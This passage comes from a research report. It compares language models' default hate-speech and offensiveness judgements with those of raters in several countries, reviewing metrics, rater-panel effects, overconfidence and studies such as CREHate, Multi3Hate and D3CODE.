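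Having few raters makes every country look further from the model than it is on all of these scores, especially countries where opinion is divided. With five raters per country, the share who call a post offensive can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. If 80% of a country's people would call a post offensive, a panel of five will be unanimous about one time in three. A model that correctly gives 0.80 will then have an infinite Kullback-Leibler divergence from the panel if the model's distribution is the first argument. The other scores stay finite but are inflated. For example, a model that correctly gives 0.50 for an evenly split population will still have a mean absolute difference of about 0.19 from panels of five, compared with about 0.08 for a model that correctly gives 0.95 where 95% of people agree.

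Small panels also make majority labels less reliable. Lee, An and Thorne cite a project that collected 100 new answers to each of its sentence-pair questions. The new majority answer differed from the original label in 22% of cases.

### Comparing the order of the posts

A correlation measures whether the posts that the model finds more offensive are also those that more raters find offensive. Pearson's correlation does this with the numbers themselves:

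$$r = \frac{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}}$$

where $\bar m$ and $\bar h$ are the averages. It is 1 if the points lie on a straight rising line. Country C's shares are exactly 0.25 below the model's probabilities on every post, so its correlation is a perfect 1.00. It is 0.86 for A and 0.76 for B.

Spearman's rho is the same calculation after replacing each number with its rank, so that only the order counts. It gives 0.89 for A, 0.80 for B and 1.00 for C. Kendall's tau instead looks at pairs of posts and asks whether the model and the raters put each pair in the same order. The version called tau-b allows for ties:

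$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - T_m)(N - T_h)}}$$

$N$ is the number of pairs, $C$ and $D$ are the numbers of pairs that the model and the raters put in the same order and in opposite orders, and $T_m$ and $T_h$ are the numbers of pairs tied in the model's scores and in the raters' scores. Four posts make six pairs. Country B's raters reverse posts 2 and 3 and agree with the model on the other five pairs, so tau-b is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Country A's raters tie posts 1 and 2 and posts 3 and 4, and put the other four pairs in the model's order, so tau-b is 4/√(6 × 4) = 0.82. Country C's tau-b is 1.00.

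Correlations don't measure how strict the model is overall. The model calls two posts offensive and C's majority calls none, yet C's correlation is perfect. Alipour and colleagues found correlations between 0.47 and 0.85 between models' labels and human ones across their five datasets. These figures show that models and raters tend to label the same texts offensive, but not whether the models use that label too often.

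| Score | A | B | C | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 100% | 50% | 50% | A |
| Cohen's kappa | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | A |
| F1 for "offensive" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | A |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.375 | 0.10 | 0.25 | B |
| Kullback-Leibler, model first | infinite | 0.03 | 0.27 | B |
| Kullback-Leibler, raters first | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.22 | B |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.06 | B |
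| Pearson's correlation | 0.86 | 0.76 | 1.00 | C |
| Spearman's rho | 0.89 | 0.80 | 1.00 | C |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.82 | 0.67 | 1.00 | C |

When resemblance is scored by labels, the model is closer to Country A because its labels match those of A's majority. A platform that used the model only to keep or remove posts would treat all four posts as A's majority would, even though A's raters are unanimous where the model is close to undecided. When resemblance is scored by distance, the model is closer to Country B because B's raters are about as divided as the model is unsure. That would be useful to a moderator who wants to send contested posts to a person, but following the model's labels would mean overruling B's majority on half of the posts.

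C is closer to the model on order because its raters rank the posts as the model does and only have a higher threshold for calling something offensive. A platform in C could act only on probabilities above, say, 0.75, and the model's labels would then match C's majority on all four posts. No change of threshold would achieve this for B, because B's raters object more to post 3 than to post 2, while the model gives post 2 the higher probability.

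### When the model is nearly always certain

The model in the example gives unusually moderate probabilities, all between 0.30 and 0.70. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, found that real models are much more confident, even about posts that divide people. They used 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 American election and Black Lives Matter, each labelled offensive or not by five raters. All the raters were in the United States, according to *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025). The dataset therefore can't show differences between countries, but it does show what happens as raters become more divided.

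Lu and colleagues asked 11 models from 2024 whether each tweet was offensive, yes or no, at five temperatures between 0 and 1, and used the share of "yes" answers as the model's confidence. They calculated the mean squared error between this share and the share of raters who had called the tweet offensive. GPT-4o did best overall. For comparison, the last column below shows the error of a program that always answers 0.5.

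| Split among the five raters | GPT-4o matches the majority | GPT-4o's squared error | Error of a constant 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 94.0% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 4 to 1 | 80.7% | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 3 to 2 | 59.9% | 0.19 | 0.01 |

It is not very surprising that GPT-4o matches the majority less often on more divided posts. One of the five raters picked at random would match the majority on 80% of the posts that split four to one and 60% of those that split three to two, and GPT-4o's rates were almost exactly the same. Its certainty is the bigger problem. On the most divided posts, GPT-4o had an error of 0.19, while a program that always answered 0.5 would have had an error of 0.01. Even a model that picked the majority label every time with complete certainty would have had an error of 0.16.

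Each model also gave consistent answers on these posts, with Cohen's kappa above 0.75 between its answers at different temperatures. But GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 often gave different answers from each other, with a kappa of only 0.28.

The method probably exaggerates the certainty somewhat. Two of the five answers came from temperatures of 0 and 0.25, where a model has little chance to vary, and with only five answers the method can't register a probability of, say, 0.9. Lu and colleagues did not try token probabilities, which they say might be more informative. They also report that the rank correlation between confidence and the raters' split falls sharply on divided posts, from 0.81 to 0.23 for GPT-4o. But within each row of the table the raters' shares take only two values (0.4 and 0.6 in the last row), so the fall mostly reflects the model matching the majority less often.

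*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) supports part of this result. Across a range of text-labelling studies, it found that models agree much less with people, and with each other, on texts that divide human raters. It attributes much of this to ambiguity in the texts or instructions rather than to errors by the models. Because it measured only agreement, it doesn't show whether the newest models are as overconfident as those of 2024.

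Overconfidence affects comparisons between countries because a model that is always certain will look closer to countries whose raters are nearly unanimous. Suppose the model in the four-post example keeps the same labels but gives probabilities of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Its mean absolute difference becomes 0 for A, 0.475 for B and 0.375 for C, and its Jensen-Shannon divergence becomes 0 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.24 for C. The change in confidence alone moves B from the closest country to the furthest.

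The effect does not require the model to match one country's labels more often than another's. Suppose a completely certain model matches the majority label on a share $a$ of a country's posts, and that a share $c$ of the raters is in the majority on each post. The model is off by $1-c$ when it matches the majority and by $c$ when it does not, so the mean absolute difference is

$$a(1-c) + (1-a)c$$

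If a model agrees with each of two countries on 80% of posts, its distance is 0.23 from a country whose raters split 95 to 5 and 0.41 from one whose raters split 65 to 35. By this measure, the more united country is closer whenever the agreement rate is above 50%. Jensen-Shannon divergence penalizes a confident mistake about a united country more heavily, so in this example the threshold rises to about 70%.

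In practice the advantage is probably larger, because models also match the majority more often when raters agree, as GPT-4o did. This affects agreement rates too. A low divergence from a country may mainly reflect agreement among its raters, which is hard to rule out unless researchers also report how consistent each country's raters are. Alipour and colleagues likewise count agreement within a group among the factors that affect how well a model matches it.

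## Which country's majority labels do models match most often?

The strongest model in each of the two five-country studies matched American majority labels more often than any other country's. The weaker models were less consistent, especially on Lee and colleagues' English posts, where three of the five models matched British labels most often and one of those three matched American labels least often. The models date from 2022 to 2024, and nobody seems to have published either comparison with newer ones.

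### English posts

Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, along with three models that anyone can download: Orca 2 from Microsoft, Flan-T5 from Google and OPT from Meta. The test was zero-shot, meaning the prompt contained no labelled examples, but it did include the definition of hate speech that the raters had read. Some of the five prompt wordings asked for a classification ("Answer if this post is hate or not"), while others asked for something closer to an opinion ("Do you think this is a hate speech?"). None mentioned a country. The models almost always picked one of the two options, so refusals can't explain the results.

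The table gives each model's agreement rate with each country over all 1,580 posts, in per cent, averaged over the ten prompt formats.

| Model | United States | United Kingdom | Australia | South Africa | Singapore | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.64 | 79.66 | 78.02 | 78.03 | 74.65 | 5.99 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.62 | 72.47 | 72.39 | 69.28 | 71.94 | 3.19 |
| Orca 2 | 69.09 | 69.99 | 69.80 | 68.80 | 68.61 | 1.38 |
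| Flan-T5 | 67.49 | 68.58 | 68.28 | 68.35 | 68.15 | 1.09 |
| OPT | 69.29 | 66.25 | 64.68 | 66.94 | 64.11 | 5.18 |

GPT-4 and OPT matched American majority labels most often, and the other three models matched British ones most often. GPT-4 matched American labels on about 95 more posts than Singaporean labels, but on only about 15 more than British labels. GPT-3.5 matched Singaporean labels more often than American ones. Flan-T5 matched American labels least often, though its scores for the five countries are so close that their order means little.

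The difference between a model's highest and lowest score was statistically significant only for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. OPT's difference was larger than GPT-3.5's but not significant. The test appears to compare scores across the ten prompt formats, so this is probably because OPT's answers depended more on the prompt's wording.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the GPT models lean towards the core Anglosphere, and on average the models do. GPT-4 matched the three core countries on 79.4% of posts and the other two on 76.3%. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 71.8% and 70.6%. But GPT-4 matched South Africa as often as it matched Australia, and the three core countries took the top three places only with Orca 2, whose scores did not differ significantly between countries.

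Singapore's low score with GPT-4 may be partly due to Singapore's raters rather than a bias in the model. Their labels differed most from those of the other countries, so a model that followed the common view of all five countries would probably also match Singapore least.

Singapore's labels also seem harder to predict, even for models trained on them. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues trained copies of seven smaller BERT-type language models, each copy on a single country's labels, and tested them on posts they had not seen. The copies trained and tested on Singapore's labels averaged a macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for "hate" and "non-hate") of 66 out of 100, compared with 69 to 71 for the other countries. The test set had only about 240 posts, so these differences are uncertain. Difficulty probably doesn't fully explain GPT-4's gap between the two countries, because the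 gap remained on posts where each country's raters were unanimous.

### Where the posts came from

Models often agreed most with one country's labels on CREHate's older, mostly North American posts and with a different country's on the newer posts collected for the other four countries.

| Model | Older posts: highest score | Older posts: lowest score | Newer posts: highest score | Newer posts: lowest score |
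|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States, 82.13 | Singapore, 75.34 | United States, 78.21 | Singapore, 73.54 |
| GPT-3.5 | Australia, 75.75 | South Africa, 73.20 | United Kingdom, 67.13 | South Africa, 62.87 |
| Orca 2 | United States, 72.58 | Singapore, 70.87 | United Kingdom, 66.38 | South Africa, 63.32 |
| Flan-T5 | United States, 72.86 | Singapore, 70.35 | Singapore, 64.55 | United States, 58.72 |
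| OPT | United States, 68.75 | Singapore, 63.06 | United States, 70.18 | Australia, 65.36 |

The 6.79-point gap that Lee and colleagues quote for GPT-4 comes from the older posts alone. The gap is 4.67 points on the newer posts and 5.99 points over all posts.

Four of the five models came closest to the United States on the older posts, but only GPT-4 and OPT did so on the newer ones. Flan-T5's ranking reversed because its agreement with American labels fell by 14 points between the two sets, while its agreement with Singapore's fell by only 6. GPT-3.5 and Orca 2 also lost more agreement with the United States than with any other country (12 and 9 points). Testing only the older posts would have made the lean towards the United States look much more general than it is.

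The American labels may be less reliable for the newer posts, none of which were collected for the United States. An American rater may not know the group or party that a South African comment attacks, and may have to guess. The models may also have seen some of the older posts during training, because researchers published them in a 2020 collection with labels from North American raters. Lee and colleagues took the posts from that collection's test set, which developers are supposed to keep out of training, but text on the open web is hard to exclude completely.

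Differences in strictness could also contribute. Raters called a smaller share of the newer posts hateful, so a model that overuses the hate label would agree with them less often on those posts, and its agreement would drop most for the countries with the most lenient raters. The agreement rates alone don't show which of these explanations is right.

GPT-4 is an exception to the general pattern because it matched the United States most often on both sets. On the newer posts, its scores for the three core Anglosphere countries were 76% to 78%, compared with about 74% for South Africa and Singapore. The Anglosphere lean that Lee and colleagues describe is therefore clearest for GPT-4 on posts from outside the United States. However, they combine all 600 newer posts in each score, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 matched Singapore's raters any better on posts from Singapore.

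Four models matched every country's majority labels less often on the newer posts, but OPT matched those of every country except South Africa more often. Lee and colleagues also write that accuracy was lower on the newer posts for every country, which is not true of OPT.

### Memes in five languages

Bui and colleagues tested five vision-language models, which accept images as well as text: GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2-VL, LLaVA OneVision and InternVL2. Each model judged the 300 memes in all five languages, once from the image alone and once with the caption added to the prompt as text, for a total of 50 combinations of model, language and input. The prompts in this test were in English and did not mention a country.

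American labels had the highest agreement rate in 42 of the 50 combinations. Indian labels had the lowest in 30 and Chinese labels in 19. The United States was significantly ahead of the lowest country in 39 combinations, but significantly ahead of the second-highest in only 18. All 50 combinations use the same 300 memes and the same panels of raters, so they are not independent evidence. If the American panel were unusually easy to match, it would have an advantage in every combination.

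GPT-4o had the highest scores and leaned most consistently toward one country. It came closest to the United States in all ten of its combinations, and the United States' lead over the second-closest country was significant in eight. The table shows two of these combinations, one for InternVL2 and, for comparison, the score of a program that labels every meme as not hateful. The models judged the memes from the image alone.

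| | United States | Germany | Mexico | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English memes | 75.8 | 72.2 | 69.2 | 63.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4o, Hindi memes | 69.7 | 68.1 | 68.7 | 65.4 | 68.2 |
| InternVL2, Hindi memes | 48.4 | 42.4 | 46.4 | 43.2 | 40.9 |
| Program that calls nothing hateful | 49 | 41 | 45 | 40 | 37 |

On the English memes, GPT-4o matched the American label on about 11 more memes than the German label and about 38 more than the Indian one. On the Hindi memes, it matched the American label on only three more memes than the Mexican one.

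InternVL2's scores on the Hindi memes are close to those of a program that ignores the memes. American raters called the fewest memes hateful, so any model that rarely uses the hate label will tend to match them best, regardless of how well it interprets the memes. This alone may explain at least one of the 42 American first places. But differences in how often raters called memes hateful can't explain all of GPT-4o's results. German and Indian raters called almost the same share of memes hateful (59% and 60%), yet GPT-4o's agreement with Germany on the English memes was 9 points higher than with India.

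Most of the eight exceptions came from Gemini 1.5 Pro. When it judged German memes from the image alone, it matched German labels slightly more often than American ones (70.7% and 69.5%). But it did not generally agree most with labels from the country whose language was on the meme. On Mandarin memes, for example, it matched Mexican labels 66.0% of the time, Chinese labels 63.1% and American labels 60.8%. Some of its results also varied widely across the six prompts, with a standard deviation of 14 points for its agreement with Chinese labels on Hindi memes.

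The models also did not match the labels from their developers' own country most often. Qwen2-VL, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, matched American labels on about 71% of English memes with typed captions and Chinese labels on about 58%.

Bui and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from the same families. Models with more than 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) matched every country's majority labels more often than models with fewer than 10 billion. Agreement rose by 5.6 points for the United States, 2.6 for Mexico, 2.1 for Germany and 1.1 for both India and China. The American lead over Mexico, which ranked second, therefore grew from 0.3 to 3.3 points. This trend may not hold for today's models, which differ from those of 2024 in their training as well as their size.

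The models' closer match with the United States does not seem to depend on how they interpret images. The best model that received only the caption matched the US majority label on 65.4% of the memes, Mexico's on 60.8%, and those of the other three countries on 55% to 58%.

### How close is the match by human standards?

GPT-4 matched American labels about as often as raters in one country matched the labels of another. It agreed with the American labels on 80.6% of posts, while the average pair of countries in CREHate agreed on 78.8%. British raters matched the American labels on about 82% of posts, slightly more often than GPT-4. GPT-4 matched Singapore's labels on 74.7% of posts, about as often as South African raters did (74.0%) and less often than British raters did (about 77%).

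The highest achievable score is well below 100%, because a panel of five may not share its population's majority view. Suppose a panel gives the population's majority answer with probability $q$ on every post. Two panels then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

The random panels in CREHate agreed on 81% of posts, which gives a $q$ of about 0.89. If $q$ is near 0.5 on some posts and near 1 on others, its average is lower, but never below 0.81. A model that always gave the answer most people would give would therefore match a panel of five on roughly 81% to 89% of posts. This is only a rough guide to the limit for one country, since the random panels mixed raters from all five countries. Even so, GPT-4's American score is near the lower end of that range.

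On English memes, GPT-4o also matched the American majority labels slightly less often than German raters did (75.8% against 78%). It matched the Indian labels least often, at 63.1%. American raters matched the Indian labels on 67% of the memes, even though the United States and India disagreed more than any other pair of countries.

GPT-4o came closest to the American labels every time on the memes, and American raters' agreement with other countries does not seem to explain this. Germany belongs to all three of the pairs of countries that agreed most, so a model that followed the view shared by most countries would have had at least as much reason to match Germany. The explanation is more plausible for CREHate, where the United Kingdom belongs to both of the pairs that agreed most. GPT-3.5, Orca 2 and Flan-T5 may have matched British labels best because those labels were near the middle,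 rather than because the models lean towards Britain in particular.

### Gestures that offend in some countries

A model's default judgement can resemble American raters' even if the model can correctly identify what people elsewhere find offensive. Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *Mind the Gesture*, using 25 hand and body gestures. Crossed fingers, for instance, mean good luck in the United States but can offend women in parts of Vietnam. The dataset covers 288 gesture-country pairs across 85 countries.

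About five raters judged each combination of gesture and country. They came from the country's region, such as South-eastern Asia, but not always from the country itself. A gesture counted as offensive if at least three raters called it rude or worse, or if at least one called it hateful. This is not a majority label, because one rater could override the other four.

Because the prompts named the country, the answers show whether a model is better informed about offence in the United States than elsewhere. They do not show its default judgements, so they should not be compared with the results from CREHate and Multi3Hate. Yerukola and colleagues conclude that every type of model they tested was better informed about the United States. Llama 3.2 Vision, for example, classified 65% of cases correctly for the United States and 48.3% for other countries.

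GPT-4o is a partial exception. For gestures that are harmless in the United States but offensive elsewhere, it was right about the other countries 86.7% of the time and about the United States only 30% of the time, probably because it called too many gestures offensive everywhere. Over the whole dataset, it correctly identified 87% of the offensive pairings of gesture and country but only 42% of the harmless ones. A model that overpredicts offence will appear accurate for any country where the gesture is offensive. The US figure is also based on only ten gestures.

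GPT-4o made the opposite mistake when the question suggested the American meaning. Yerukola and colleagues showed it pictures of the ten gestures and asked, for example, whether one could use the gesture to wish someone luck in Vietnam. It approved the gesture in 82.8% of cases where local raters considered it offensive. GPT-4o was too strict when asked for a rating but too lenient when asked for practical advice, so the form of the question can matter a great deal even for the same country.

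The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024.

### Newer models

Later studies have used parts of both datasets for other purposes. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) tested whether giving a model a persona changes its hate speech judgements. It used 365 CREHate posts that a majority in each of the five countries had called hateful, so any model would match all five countries equally often on these posts.

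*Seeing Hate Differently* (2025) prompts models with descriptions of raters' nationality, age, religion, politics and other traits, and asks them whether people with that background would call a post hateful. This tests how well a model predicts particular people's answers. Measuring its default judgement requires a prompt with no such description.

The closest thing to a newer test is a study of hateful memes by Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*. The models they tested include three from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL. They used six existing datasets, one each in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. They credit the German dataset, which contains 179 memes, to Bui and colleagues. They describe the memes in all six as locally created, but the German captions in Multi3Hate are translations from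 English.

Wang and colleagues report that the models lean towards Western norms, but their design can't show which country's raters a model resembles. Each dataset has its own memes and a single set of labels, so a higher score in one language may only mean that its memes were easier. The scores also don't follow a Western pattern. With English prompts and no examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a macro-F1 of 0.756 on the Arabic memes, 0.650 on the English, 0.635 on the German and 0.610 on the Bengali.

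Llama 4 Maverick's result on the German memes is a reason not to assume that newer models lean toward the same country's raters as the 2024 models did. Its macro-F1 was 0.367, the score it would get by calling all 179 memes hateful. Other patterns of error could produce the same score, but if Llama 4 was that strict, it would probably match the Chinese raters in Multi3Hate most, since they called the most memes hateful, and the American raters least.

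## Which countries' graded ratings do models follow most closely?

There is too little evidence from graded ratings to name a country. Santy and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with those of volunteers from nine groups of countries. GPT-4 correlated most strongly with a group that includes China and Japan, ahead of the English-speaking countries, but that result depends on very few people. Davani and colleagues compared a toxicity classifier, which is not a general language model, with raters in eight regions and found the closest match in Latin America and the Arab countries. Both tests date from 2023.

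### Volunteers' judgements of hate speech

Santy and colleagues took 300 texts, half hateful and half harmless, from Dynahate, a 2021 dataset. Dynahate's contributors wrote the texts themselves as examples of subtle, hard-to-detect hate speech. Visitors to LabintheWild, a website that hosts research experiments, judged the texts in a test advertised as "Do you and AI agree on what is hate speech?" By May 2023, 484 people had given 5,005 judgements.

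Each volunteer answered "hate speech", "not sure" or "not hate speech", which counted as 1, 0 and −1. The researchers averaged these scores within each group of countries, so a text would score 0.33 if two people in a group answered "hate speech" and one answered "not hate speech". The averages form a graded scale, although no volunteer gave a graded rating. The researchers calculated Pearson's correlation between the averages and each system's output. The dedicated classifiers gave a probability for every text, but GPT-4 gave only a label.

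The groups come from the World Values Survey, which clusters countries by their values and norms. The English-speaking group includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. The "Confucian" group consists of China, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong. India and Singapore are in the West and South Asia group. The table lists each volunteer under the country where they had lived longest.

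| Group | Judgements | GPT-4 | Perspective | Rewire | HateRoBERTa | Dynahate's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 4,025 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Protestant Europe | 387 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| African-Islamic | 234 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Catholic Europe | 183 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Confucian | 154 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
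| Orthodox Europe | 139 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| West and South Asia | 116 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Latin America | 65 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Baltic | 54 | 0.46 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.38 |

GPT-4 correlated most strongly with the Confucian group and least with Orthodox Europe. The three dedicated classifiers (Perspective, Rewire and HateRoBERTa) all correlated most strongly with the English-speaking group and least with the Baltic group, though Perspective's correlation with Protestant Europe was only 0.01 lower than with the English-speaking group. Dynahate's own labels also correlated most strongly with the English-speaking group, by the widest margin, and least with Catholic Europe.

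Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models align mainly with Western populations. On hate speech, their figures support this much better for Dynahate's labels than for GPT-4.

### Why most of the groups cannot be ranked

The volunteers gave about ten judgements each, so the Confucian group's 154 judgements probably came from around 15 people and the Baltic group's 54 from about five. When volunteers are grouped by current country of residence, the Baltic countries have the highest correlation with GPT-4, at 0.75. That figure is based on 14 judgements, which one or two people could have supplied.

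GPT-4's correlation with the Confucian group is 0.11 higher than with the English-speaking group. Even if each of the 154 judgements concerned a different text, the difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. The five lowest groups, from Orthodox Europe at 0.13 to the African-Islamic countries at 0.25, are also too close to rank. The English-speaking group's lead over Orthodox Europe is larger, at up to 2.9 standard errors.

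The size of a group also affects the correlation itself. English-speaking volunteers supplied about 13 judgements per text, while the other groups supplied between 0.2 and 1.3 on average. Averaging 13 answers cancels out much of the variation between individuals, so a model will correlate more strongly with that average than with one person's answer, even if it is no closer to the group's views. A standard formula, Spearman-Brown, estimates the effect:

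$$r_k = r\sqrt{\frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha}}$$

Here $r_k$ is the correlation with the average rating from $k$ raters, and $r$ is the correlation with the average from very many raters. Krippendorff's alpha, $\alpha$, measures how well the raters agree, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Alpha was 0.40 in the English-speaking group, so GPT-4's correlation with this group would fall from 0.41 to about 0.27 with only one judgement per text, and to about 0.33 with two. These estimates are close to its correlations with Protestant Europe (0.34) and the African-Islamic countries (0.25). The same adjustment reduces the correlation with Dynahate's labels from 0.70 to between 0.47 and 0.56, compared with 0.47 for the Confucian group. These rough estimates suggest that much of the English-speaking group's lead comes from having more raters.

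*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) re-analysed the volunteers' answers with countries sorted into four broad cultural groups. Only nine of 299 texts had at least three judgements from each of two or more groups. Knowing a volunteer's cultural group did not significantly improve predictions of their answers (p = 0.34), which Saakyan and colleagues attribute mainly to the unbalanced sample.

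The volunteers' answers were not fully independent either. After each answer, they could see an AI system's judgement and the answers of other people from their country. Some may have adjusted their later answers to be closer to those of the AI or their compatriots, but it is unclear how often this happened.

In a separate task, Santy and colleagues asked 612 volunteers how acceptable certain actions are, such as telling a woman what to do. This task did use graded ratings, on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good", and had more than twice as many judgements. GPT-4's ratings correlated equally with those of the English-speaking and Confucian groups (0.74 each) and least with those of the African-Islamic and Latin American groups (0.47 each). The correlation with Orthodox Europe was 0.67, although it was the lowest of any group for hate speech. A group's place in the ranking therefore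 depends heavily on what the volunteers are judging.

### A toxicity dataset and model compared with eight regions

The comments in D3CODE already had toxicity labels from Jigsaw, and Davani and colleagues also scored them with Perspective, a commercial toxicity classifier. They then calculated Pearson's correlation between each set of scores and the majority vote of the raters in each region, rather than comparing the scores with the full distribution of ratings.

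| | Highest correlations | Lowest correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's labels | Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, Western Europe | Sinosphere, Oceania |
| Perspective | Latin America, Arab countries | Sinosphere, Oceania |

Davani and colleagues describe the highest correlations for Jigsaw's labels as weak, which on their scale means between 0.20 and 0.40. Unless some correlations are negative, the gap between the best and worst regions is less than 0.40 and could be much smaller. Perspective's correlations were higher overall. Davani and colleagues report no test of whether the gaps between regions are larger than chance would produce, so the exact order of the regions means little.

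They point out that raters in Oceania and the Sinosphere gave the lowest offensiveness ratings, while Jigsaw's labels and Perspective both gave fairly high toxicity scores, averaging 0.43 and 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. A difference in averages cannot by itself lower Pearson's correlation, but it could matter indirectly if raters in these regions called so many comments "not offensive at all" that their ratings hardly varied.

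The Sinosphere's low correlation may also partly reflect disagreement among its raters. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.09 within the Sinosphere, 0.13 within Latin America and 0.12 within Oceania. With three raters per comment, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that a model equally close to the views of all three regions would have a correlation about 14% lower in the Sinosphere, but only 3% lower in Oceania, than in Latin America. These figures are approximate because the formula assumes averages, not majority votes, but disagreement among raters probably doesn't explain Oceania's position.

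The two studies give conflicting results for Perspective. Australians and New Zealanders belong to the English-speaking group, which Perspective correlated with best in the volunteer study. In D3CODE, they make up Oceania, one of Perspective's two worst matches. The studies used different texts, and the volunteers judged hate speech while D3CODE's raters judged offensiveness. The English-speaking group also had far more raters per text than Oceania did.

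Davani and colleagues are particularly concerned about Perspective's low correlation with North American raters because they assume that North American websites are the main users of its English version. If so, the classifier does not agree most closely with raters from the region whose comments it mostly judges.

### How a lean in training labels reaches a model

A dedicated classifier learns from texts that people have already labelled. Training adjusts its probabilities to fit those labels as closely as possible. For a certain kind of comment, let $s$ be the share of training labels that are "offensive" and $p$ the probability the classifier gives to "offensive". A common training method minimises the following penalty:

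$$-s\log p-(1-s)\log(1-p)$$

The penalty is lowest when $p$ equals $s$. Suppose 80% of raters in country A but only 30% in country B find a certain kind of joke offensive. If 90% of the labels come from A, then $s$ is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.75. A well-trained classifier will give such jokes a probability of about 0.75, which is close to the 80% in A and far from the 30% in B. If each country had supplied half of the labels, the probability would be 0.55.

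The choice of texts can also bias a tool towards one country. Santy and colleagues describe a researcher born in the United States who starts with statements centred on that country and builds a tool that may miss an Indian insult for journalists. More labels from Indian raters would not fix this if the training texts never included the insult.

Some of the results fit this explanation. Dynahate's raters were mostly British and native English speakers, and its labels correlated best with the English-speaking volunteers' ratings, at least before adjusting for the number of raters. Jigsaw's labels and Perspective, which also comes from Jigsaw, had their lowest correlations with the same two regions. Davani and colleagues suggest that the labels and Perspective may match several poorer regions more closely because the industry relies on crowdworkers there, but they give no figures for where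 Jigsaw's raters lived.

A classifier trained on a group's labels may not learn the group's judgements, though. Saakyan and colleagues trained two open models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B, to predict the verdicts of raters from four cultural groups. They grouped countries by two World Values Survey scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. On D3CODE, the trained models did not consistently outperform a program that calls every comment unsafe. When a group's judgements are hard to learn even from its own labels, a small imbalance in the training labels may have little effect.

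A general language model's lean is much harder to infer from the people who labelled its data. The model first learns from a vast amount of text, most of which has no offensiveness labels. Developers then tune it with example answers, human feedback and often written rules. The people who give feedback usually compare possible replies, so they influence the model's judgements of offensive posts only indirectly.

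In an earlier version of their paper, Davani and colleagues argue that human annotations and feedback carry cultural and moral views into language models. Models therefore likely lean toward some views over others, but predicting which ones would require knowing who gave the feedback and what instructions they received. Developers disclose little of this, and even published safety datasets often omit the relevant details. From 1,062 candidate records, Saakyan and colleagues found only eight datasets that reported both where raters came from and demographic traits such as age and gender.

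### Newer models

There is very little direct evidence about models from 2025 and 2026. The most informative test would compare a model's default judgements with the rating distributions of several countries on the same items, but very few such tests seem to have been published.

Saakyan and colleagues tested two small, fairly recent models, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash, but they told the models to judge as raters from each of the four cultural groups would, so the results do not measure the models' default judgements. Both models did better than the program that labels everything unsafe on CREHate and on a set of chatbot conversations judged by American and Indian raters. On D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with raters from all four groups, neither did so consistently, as both did no better than the program for secular countries that emphasise survival or for traditional countries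 that emphasise self-expression.

This test also reduced graded ratings to a yes-or-no answer. Any rating above the lowest point on D3CODE's scale counted as "unsafe", so a comment that most of a group found slightly offensive received the same label as one they found extremely offensive.

*Disability Across Cultures* (2025) comes closer to the right design. It had 130 disabled people in the United States, 45 in India, and both Western and Indian language models rate comments numerically for toxicity and ableism. It can show whether a model's ratings are closer to those of the American or Indian raters, but not whether a third country's would be closer still. Its results also concern ableism and the views of disabled people, so they may not apply to other offensive content or to the general population.

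Liu and colleagues compared newer models with many countries, but on survey questions rather than offensive posts. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* covers offensiveness ratings and compares how closely models agree with different demographic groups of raters. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists multilingual benchmarks with cross-cultural annotations and shared evaluation methods among the things the field still needs.

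Davani and colleagues have released D3CODE, so a first test of newer models would not require new raters. Researchers could ask current models for default ratings of the D3CODE comments and compare them with the ratings from all eight regions. The comparison would be imprecise for any single comment but would cover more than 4,500.

### Do these results agree with those from majority labels?

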